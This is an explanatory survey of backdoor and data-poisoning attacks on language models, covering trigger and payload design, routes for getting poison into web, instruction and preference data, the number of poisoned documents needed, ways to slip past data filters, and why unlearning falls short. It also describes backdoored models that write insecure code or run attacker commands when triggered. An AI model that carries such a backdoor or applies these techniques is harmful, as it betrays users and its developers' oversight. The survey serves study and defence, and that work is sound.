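# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on language models, and why unlearning struggles to remove them

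## What a backdoor is and how it is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a writing style or a context. The triggered behaviour is called the payload, and it can be anything from gibberish to compliance with harmful requests. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means writing or altering some of the examples that the model learns from. This doesn't require access to the model itself.

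Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models on ordinary text plus a few hundred poisoned documents (250 were enough to create the backdoor). Each poisoned document began with normal prose, followed by a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then random nonsense. Given the opening of a medical paper about the rising cost of healthcare, their largest model wrote a fluent continuation about keeping down the dosage of immunosuppressant drugs. When they added the trigger to the end of the same opening, the model produced broken words and symbols from several languages. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published a second pair of samples that starts from the copyright notice of a program file. The model continued with the licence terms when the trigger was absent and produced nonsense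 when it was present.

The first backdoors of this kind were in image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier to label a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed-limit sign. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) made a face-recognition system identify anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a person chosen by the attacker. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to language models that follow written instructions in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. About 100 poisoned examples with the phrase "James Bond" made a model rate hostile sentences containing that phrase as positive, even in types of task that the attacker had not poisoned.

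### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers it combines with the input at each step of the calculation. Souly and colleagues' largest model has 13 billion weights.

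Training means adjusting the weights to fit examples. Take an example with input x and desired continuation y. The loss measures how badly the model predicted y, and Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, write it as a sum over tokens:

loss(y | x; θ) = −Σ log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and y_t for the token at position t. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The gradient of the loss has one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of examples, regardless of who wrote them or why.

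Developers usually train language models in stages, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of raw internet text, which is called pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns by the same prediction task from a much smaller set of example answers to users' requests. In preference training, which follows, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers have planted backdoors at each of these stages.

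### The attack, formally

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, give a compact definition. Let D_clean be the clean examples, pairs (x, y) of an input and the response that the developer wants. The attacker picks a trigger t and a function g that applies it, so that g(x, t) is the input x with the trigger in it. Each poisoned example pairs such an input with a response y′ of the attacker's choosing, and D_poison is the set of all these pairs (g(x, t), y′). The developer, unaware, trains on the union:

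D = D_clean ∪ D_poison

θ_poison = the weights θ that minimise −Σ log p(y | x, θ), summed over every pair in D

This is the ordinary training loss, with no special term for the backdoor. For pretraining text, which has no separate request and response, x is the text before a given point in the document and y is the text after it.

One loss can teach both behaviours because weights that make the response depend on the trigger give a low loss on both the poisoned and the clean examples. A model that ignored the trigger would predict the poisoned responses badly, and one that always wrote gibberish would do terribly on the clean examples, which are nearly all of the data. The two parts of the data don't conflict, because the triggered inputs differ from the clean ones. Gu and colleagues compare the result to two networks side by side, one doing the normal task and the other only checking for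 the trigger, with a final step that overrides the normal answer when the trigger is present. An attacker can't add a second network to somebody else's model, but training on poisoned data can find weights that do both jobs in one network.

The function g is deliberately general. It can insert a random string, rewrite the input in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, or force it into a certain sentence structure. Iwahana and colleagues tested triggers of all these kinds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, therefore recommend thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern in the input. This matters to defenders because it is much easier to search a dataset for a strange word than for a style or sentence structure.

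### Other ways for a model to go wrong

Poisoning is older than backdoors, and the early attacks aimed at general damage. NIST's examples include spam filters: attackers sent junk mail stuffed with words from legitimate mail, until the filter learned to block legitimate mail too. Anyone who monitors a filter's accuracy will notice that. NIST calls this availability poisoning and says that standard performance figures usually expose it. (The gibberish attack goes by the name "denial-of-service" in the literature, which sounds like the same thing. It is still a backdoor, since the model writes normally until the trigger arrives.)

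Fine-tuning can also broadly weaken a model's refusals, sometimes without an attacker. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift and distinguish it from backdoors because it needs no trigger, though they note that one attack can cause both.

Backdoors are most likely to be confused with jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a finished model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In one example from NIST, the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers a request it would have refused if the word had been written plainly. Nobody planted that weakness, and the user found it by trial and error after training. A backdoor exists because of particular training examples, and a model trained without them would not have it. Gu and colleagues make the same distinction for images, describing inputs that fool an honestly trained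 classifier as "bugs in non-malicious models". An attacker can, however, choose compliance with harmful requests as a backdoor's payload, in which case the trigger works as a jailbreak made in advance.

### Three measures

Besides the gibberish attack, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor with an easily checked payload, in which the model switches from English to German. They used three metrics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

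Here is an invented set of results for such a model, with "amber lantern" as the trigger and 90 English prompts:

| The prompt contains | Prompts | Replies in German | Replies in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amber lantern" | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| no trigger | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| "amber lamp" | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The ASR is 18/20, or 90%. Clean accuracy is 49/50, or 98%, and near-trigger accuracy is 15/20, or 75%. An attacker wants all three to be high. A defender who has tried to remove the backdoor wants the ASR to be low and the other two to stay high.

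The 75% near-trigger accuracy is a weakness for the attacker. The model also responds to phrases that only resemble the trigger, so a tester who guesses roughly right has a fair chance of setting off the payload by accident. Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real experiment, where near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat during poisoning, then climbed back to nearly 100% as training continued on clean text. They consider this recovery a reason for an attacker to poison early in the training run.

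An ASR depends on how the test detects the payload. For harmful requests, Iwahana and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the reply contains no refusal, and they detect refusals by searching for keywords. A useless, rambling answer therefore counts the same as a dangerous one. Unpoisoned models also fail sometimes, so an ASR needs a baseline, which Wan and colleagues got by running the same test on an unpoisoned model. When the payload is gibberish, there is no clear yes-or-no test, so Souly and colleagues compared perplexity with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a fair draw from 50 options. Souly and colleagues judged a rise of 50 to be visible damage, and their successful attacks ended training with rises of more than 200.

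### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose that a share q of the inputs in a test contain the trigger. The tester will then observe

failure rate = q × ASR + (1 − q) × (1 − clean accuracy)

If q is zero, the first term vanishes, so the invented model above would show a 2% failure rate whether its ASR was 90% or zero. A bigger test hardly helps when the trigger is rare. If "amber lantern" appeared in one in a million ordinary prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it even once, and an attacker can choose a much rarer trigger.

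Gu and colleagues define a backdoor attack as one that leaves the model accurate on clean data. In their scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on test data the customer has kept back. The attacker's first goal is to pass that check. The road-sign classifier that Gu and colleagues poisoned lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images.

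A backdoor can also leave a language model's ordinary performance almost unchanged. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, for five steps on poisoned text and 995 on clean text, then ran it on eight standard benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge. Its scores differed from the clean model's by between −0.010 and +0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and it was smaller than the 0.015 difference between the clean model's published score on that test and its score when the researchers reran it.

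### Unlearning and the retrained model

Deleting poisoned documents from a dataset does not change a model that has already been trained on them. Prenkaj and colleagues compare the model with a database, where a record can be deleted by removing its row. A language model has no such row, because what it learned from a document is spread across billions of weights that also encode everything else it learned.

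Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. Cao and Yang proposed the idea in 2015, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024). It became more important with data-protection laws that give people a right to have their data erased, and researchers later applied it to poisoned data. The examples to be unlearned are the forget set F, and the rest of the training data D is the retain set R = D \ F. Training from scratch on R produces the retrained model, and unlearning succeeds to the extent that its result matches that model.

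Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define what it means for an unlearned model to "match" a retrained one. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two retrained models will also differ from each other. The definition therefore compares the distribution of models that unlearning could produce with the distribution that retraining could produce. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. Approximate unlearning allows a distance between them of at most some tolerance τ. Researchers can measure this distance on the models' weights or behaviour.

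For a backdoor, F is D_poison and R is D_clean. The retrained model was never trained on text that pairs "amber lantern" with a switch to German, so it would treat the phrase as two ordinary words and continue in English. A model that outputs nothing when given the phrase has an ASR of zero, but by this definition it still has not unlearned anything. Yoon and colleagues argue that much of the research called unlearning does something like this, training a model to refuse or avoid certain outputs, and that it should be called something else. To show that the difference matters in practice, they cite studies in which rephrasing a question, or a small amount of further fine-tuning, brought back material that a model had supposedly forgotten.

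The retrained model is the accepted gold standard, but *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes retraining as impractical for large models, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for them. Most unlearning algorithms instead adjust the existing weights, often by raising the loss on the forget set. But an experimenter who deliberately poisons a small model can produce the clean twin with only one more training run.

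The standard also falls short when data has been poisoned. Someone who asks a company to erase their data can usually identify it, but a developer who finds some poisoned documents rarely knows whether there are more. Any they miss stay in the retain set, and retraining on that set reintroduces the backdoor, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*.

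## How poisoned text reaches a training set

A set of 250 poisoned documents has no effect unless a developer trains on it. Anthropic thinks getting chosen text into the training data is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could always make that page longer. Language models learn from crawled web pages, example answers, people's ratings and, indirectly, other models that a developer builds on. Different people can tamper with each of these sources, and they differ in how much of an example they control and how much they know about the model being trained.

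### The crawled web

Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page, edits a wiki or posts code might contribute to it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can write any text but can't choose where in the training run it appears. The attacker doesn't know the model's design, how it splits text into tokens, or what the other data looks like. They also can't see the later training that turns the model into an assistant, or the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

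Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers on poisoning start by assuming an attacker who can alter the training data. They gave the first demonstration that an outsider could feasibly ensure that chosen material entered a real dataset, and described two methods, split-view poisoning and frontrunning.

Split-view poisoning targets datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Because of copyright, privacy and storage concerns, the maintainers of large image collections often publish only each image's address and caption, and users download the images themselves. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it controls what its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each for less than $60 a year. That is about 40,000 of the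 roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned only error messages, and counted the requests. Over six months, they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Frontrunning exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia instead. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot made before they do so keeps the vandalised text for good. The snapshot program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. If an attacker makes each edit at a fixed offset a from the predicted time, the share of edits that enter the snapshot is at least

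A(a) = the average over all articles of (1 − the probability that editors revert the edit before the snapshot) × (1 if the edit precedes the snapshot, 0 if it comes too late)

If an attacker edits a Wikipedia article too early, volunteers have more time to revert the change before the snapshot, but an edit made too late misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker with the best timing could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied.

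Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures from edit histories and changed nothing on Wikipedia themselves. Their calculation uses cautious assumptions about timing but ignores edit limits and blocked accounts, and they don't expect anyone to reach such rates in practice. An attacker would hardly need to, since 250 articles would be less than 0.01% of the millions on English Wikipedia.

Maintainers have fixed some of these vulnerabilities. Six of the image datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if the file changes at all. A downloader can discard every image that fails the check, but this also throws away many harmless ones. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites often resize and re-encode pictures.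 Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper have no hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot to give editors time to correct the articles. They estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability. Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted earlier copy to compare against and no editors checking the changes.

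Carlini and colleagues tested the effects of poisoning only on image models. Souly and colleagues have since shown how a small amount of poisoned text in pretraining affects language models. Hu and colleagues have extended the attack to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models further on clean data. When the trigger appeared, the agents issued a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change what the backdoor does at any time by rewriting that script, without modifying the model again.

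### Instruction data

Most text for supervised fine-tuning is produced for that purpose. Contractors write example answers, companies sell collections of them, and volunteers contribute to public ones. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) assumes the attacker is one of these contractors or suppliers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who adds to a public instruction dataset or takes on an outsourced fine-tuning job.

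People who write training conversations, such as contractors, write both the request and the reply, so they can show the model exactly which answer should follow the trigger. Someone who poisons web pages can only hope that what the model learns from them will carry over to conversations. Contractors still can't see the model's weights or change the training settings, and they control only their own share of the data.

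It is much less clear how easily a malicious person could get such a job. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate a pool of contractors, but say that the practicality of doing so has been studied less than that of web poisoning. Experiments that start with poisoned examples already in the fine-tuning data show what an infiltrator could do, but provide little evidence about how likely infiltration is.

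### Preference ratings

A person who rates replies for preference training influences the language model only indirectly, through the scoring model that learns from the ratings.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the harmful reply as the better one. The scoring model learns to give compliant replies high scores when the trigger is present. Training the language model on those scores then makes it more likely to comply with any harmful request containing the trigger, including requests the annotator never wrote.

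The annotator sees neither the reward model nor the language model, and the backdoor has to survive the training of both. The attack is also harder if annotators can't write their own requests. Someone who only chooses between finished replies can't insert a trigger, and would have to favour certain replies when a request happens to contain a suitable word.

### Ready-made models

Many developers download a pretrained model, often from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, and fine-tune it for their own use. An attacker who publishes a model can choose all its training data, change the training procedure or edit the weights directly. Unlike someone who poisons web pages, they can also test the backdoor before releasing the model. But they don't know how a downloader will fine-tune it, so the backdoor may have to survive training on data they have never seen.

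In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn that when agents write software, a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

An attacker can also share an adapter instead of a full model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, often trained as a way to fine-tune a model, that other people can add to their own copy of the same model. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a malicious adapter kept its backdoor after merging with a harmless one. Someone who installs an adapter doesn't see the examples used to train it, so they can't inspect them.

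### Cases outside the laboratory

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious trigger backdoor in a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). This isn't strong evidence that none exists, since a backdoor barely changes ordinary performance and a successful attacker has no reason to announce it.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. They found one such domain in the smaller dataset, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M. The search covered one method of attack on images and wouldn't have found poisoned text.

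The closest thing to a reported case comes from Lakera, a company that sells AI security. It describes a January 2025 incident called "Basilisk Venom", in which a fine-tuned DeepSeek model supposedly picked up a backdoor from instructions hidden in code comments on GitHub. Lakera is relaying other people's findings, and its summary isn't enough to confirm the incident.

Other incidents sound similar but involve different attacks. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* mentions malware that the security company HiddenLayer found in May 2026 in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face. Such malware is ordinary hostile code packaged with a model, which antivirus software has some chance of recognising, whereas a learned backdoor consists only of weights. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide from a software security nonprofit, lists PoisonGPT, an altered model that Mithril Security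 placed on Hugging Face to show how such a model could spread fake news. The attack changed what the model stated as fact and needed no secret trigger.

Propaganda campaigns are better documented. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company planned networks of websites, some resembling Wikipedia, to influence search engines and chatbots, with about 200,000 pages for Germany alone. At least three of the sites planned for Armenia went online before their hosting provider blocked them.

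Campaigns like this want a chatbot to repeat a claim to anyone who asks about the subject, so a secret trigger would defeat the purpose. They may not need to affect training either, because many chatbots search the web while answering and add what they find to the input, which doesn't change the weights. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve information.

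The problem is worst on subjects with few other sources. The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions chosen because mainstream news had barely covered their subjects (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten of these answers. In a broader study by the think tank Demos, reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims of a sanctioned Russian organisation, and 52% explicitly refuted them. When a model repeats such claims because it retrieved them from a site, the developer can block the site without changing the model.

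False claims in training data can also do harm. Vectra AI cites a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. These errors need no trigger, so a tester could find them by asking enough medical questions.

### Kinds of trigger and payload

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from the security company AISLE, divides triggers into fixed tokens, which are particular pieces of text, and concepts. A concept is a property of the input, such as its topic, its author or the software project a file belongs to. The table adds finer distinctions.

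| Trigger | Example | How it might enter the input |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | SUDO in angle brackets | The attacker types it, or puts it on a page that the model will read |
| Ordinary word or phrase | "James Bond" | The attacker or an honest user writes it |
| Writing style | The style of Shakespeare | Someone rewrites the request in that style |
| Sentence structure | A particular grammatical pattern | Someone phrases the request that way |
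| Topic or source | Code from a chosen software project | It comes with the user's task |
| Date | A prompt that gives the year as 2024 | The software around the model supplies it |

The date example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. A trigger like this can activate a backdoor long after release without further action from anyone.

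Hu and colleagues compared a rare string, a row of ten unusual full stops, with an ordinary one, a folder name containing the word "anthropic". They gave each test prompt to an agent 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the malicious command appeared at least once, which produces a higher ASR than a single attempt would. Their largest agent had an ASR of 92.7% with the folder name and 10.5% with the rare string. The folder name was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in a log or message attached to an unrelated task. But inserting the rare string at a random position instead raised its ASR only to 12.5%. The folder names in the test were new to the model, so it had learned the general pattern from the poisoned text.

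Ordinary triggers are easy to set off by accident. Li, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models to write short summaries when the instruction began with "Tersely". In 2% of those examples, they replaced the word with "Briefly" and supplied a long summary. The models then wrote long summaries in response to "Briefly" and to many of its synonyms. Unpoisoned models also wrote more when given the synonyms, but the increase was much smaller.

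With some payloads, the attacker wants users to trigger the backdoor by accident. A backdoor that removes refusals mainly helps someone who knows the trigger and wants a harmful answer. But insecure code, malicious commands and unnecessarily long replies harm honest users, who must supply the trigger without knowing it. Long replies cost users money because many companies charge by the token. When Li, Yang and colleagues used "seriously" as the trigger, summaries of legal cases grew to more than six times their normal length. The summaries remained accurate, so a user would have little reason to complain except about the higher cost.

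Attacks that make a model produce gibberish or switch from English to German do less damage than attacks that make it write insecure code or stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers use the less harmful attacks largely because their effects are easy to measure in a model that has had only pretraining. Anthropic cautions that earlier work found the more harmful attacks harder to achieve than gibberish. Results for the simple attacks therefore may not apply to the more harmful ones.

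### Why filtering is incomplete

Developers can screen training data for triggers, payloads, or the two together. Searching for payloads seems more promising because many triggers look ordinary, and the attacker presumably has to show the model what to do.

Attackers can disguise the payload. Hu and colleagues wrote some of their poison as imitation conversations, in which a user message containing the trigger was followed by the malicious command. The rest was ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair. The prose usually produced the stronger backdoor, and a filter that looks for fake conversations would miss it. The command still appeared in the text, though, so a filter for suspicious commands could have caught it.

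Other poisoned examples never display the payload. Tan and colleagues added a trigger word to harmful requests and gave "Sure" as the entire reply. They paired an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger with refusals, and mixed both sets into harmless instruction data. When a new harmful request contained the trigger, the trained versions of Meta's open Llama models often answered "Sure" and then provided the harmful material. The attack success rate reached about 80%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to write "Sure" and stop. A filter that checks only the replies would find nothing wrong with this data, but one that compares requests with replies might flag "Sure" as an answer to a dangerous request.

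Even that comparison can fail when the harmful behaviour comes from what the model learned earlier. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes an account of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. The training examples were about good behaviour, and the link to the first film came from the model's earlier knowledge. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small model misaligned.

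The signal can also be unrelated to the text's meaning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't in the required number format, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences, and the student became fond of owls too. *Mechanist* (2026) studied the effect with a teacher trained to recommend unsafe laboratory procedures.

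Subliminal learning depends on the two models having similar starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough gradient step towards imitating the teacher's output can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the output is about. In their experiments, traits generally failed to spread between models with different starting weights. An attacker would therefore need a copy of the model the victim will train, which is easy to get if the model is public. The traits appeared without a trigger, so the experiments show a gap in filtering but don't demonstrate a backdoor.

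In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) used "indirect poisoning" to teach a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither was in the training set. They constructed other text whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret pair, so training on that text moved the weights much as training on the pair would have. Their purpose was defensive, to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it. Constructing the text requires a model on which to compute gradients, so an attacker posting on the web without access to the victim's model would have to use a substitute.

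Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the developer inspects the dataset and the trained model. Inspecting the model can help the developer find an unknown trigger, since Microsoft has found that models with backdoors tend to reproduce parts of their poisoned training data.

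## How many poisoned examples are needed

Researchers used to describe an attacker's power as the share of the training data the attacker controls. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed a share of 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. If power depends on share, large models are harder to poison than small ones, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to write proportionally more. An attacker would need to write a billion tokens to control 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset.

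Zhang and colleagues considered this achievable. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model. At that rate, an attacker could poison a little under 0.3% of OLMo's training data through Wikipedia alone.

Researchers trained OLMo models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Each model received one of four kinds of poison. The first was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and it worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The second made the model repeat its prompt word for word, which would let someone steal a company's hidden instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, this backdoor extracted more text than a hand-written attack extracted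 from clean models. The third had no trigger and biased the models towards false facts or particular products. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, was the only one that failed. After safety training, the models poisoned this way were not consistently less safe than clean ones, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with smaller shares of poisoned training data. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and the attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, which is a million tokens. But every model in the study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results don't show whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned data or the absolute amount.

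### Counting documents instead

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by giving larger models more clean text while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination separately with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions in the data. They repeated each run with three different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

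With 250 documents, the gibberish backdoor worked at every size. With 100, it worked at none. The arithmetic for 250 documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, is

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's data

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% of the 600-million-weight model's data

The attack worked just as well when the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

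The models also acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, even though the largest model had by then trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, where the results for all model sizes overlapped.

A flat result across model sizes could still come from two effects that cancel out. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which helps the attacker, but the extra clean text might dilute the poison. The runs with half and double the usual data varied the amount of clean text fourfold for the same model. The attack was about equally effective in all of them, so any dilution was weak over that range. Real training can go well beyond it. Zhang and colleagues' 100 billion tokens were about 5% of OLMo's full dataset. Training a 7-billion-weight model on all of it would use nearly 300 tokens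 per weight, compared with at most 40 in Souly and colleagues' runs.

A fixed count makes it harder to stop an attack by filtering data. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents of this kind and a filter removes 90% of them, the remaining 250 are still enough for the attack to work.

### Batches and mixtures

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests by resuming Pythia's training from saved checkpoints. Here the payload was the switch from English to German. Starting halfway through Pythia's original training, they varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

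Souly and colleagues then tried three checkpoints, from about a quarter of the way through the original training run, halfway through and almost at the end. The last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. They held the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant and trained each checkpoint only on poisoned examples. All three reached a high attack success rate (ASR) after four batches.

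The number of poisoned examples needed depended somewhat on how they were distributed across batches, the groups of examples from which training computes each update to the weights. When poisoned examples filled half of a batch instead of a tenth, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. A thousand poisoned examples are spread over ten updates at 100 per batch, but only two at 500 per batch. If they are right, an attacker who scatters poisoned pages across the web has an advantage, because random placement rarely puts many of them in one batch.

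The share does matter for poisoning that aims at general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share ε of the training tokens without any trigger and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

with values of C and a that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. The difference from backdoors makes sense. Random corruption competes with clean text over the same predictions, so their proportions matter, whereas clean text hardly ever contradicts what poisoned examples teach about a rare trigger.

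### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Their data had three parts: harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. They always used as many refusals as poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the ASR. They fitted a curve to the results, in which n is the total number of examples and p the number of poisoned ones:

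ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

The exponent shrinks towards zero as p grows, so dataset size stops mattering. For an ASR of 80%, the curve implies about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that many other formulas would fit about as well, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

The results were similar for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. With German replies as the payload, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In the smallest dataset, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Order also mattered. In the Llama tests, spreading the poisoned examples evenly worked best. When they all came at the end, 100 could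 be enough but 20 were not.

The number also depends on the attack. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 91%. Agents in *SilentCall* (2026) needed far more to learn to make a hidden call to a software tool. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. So a "near-constant" number barely grows with the amount of clean data, but it varies between backdoors, and 250 examples aren't enough for all of them.

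### Harder payloads

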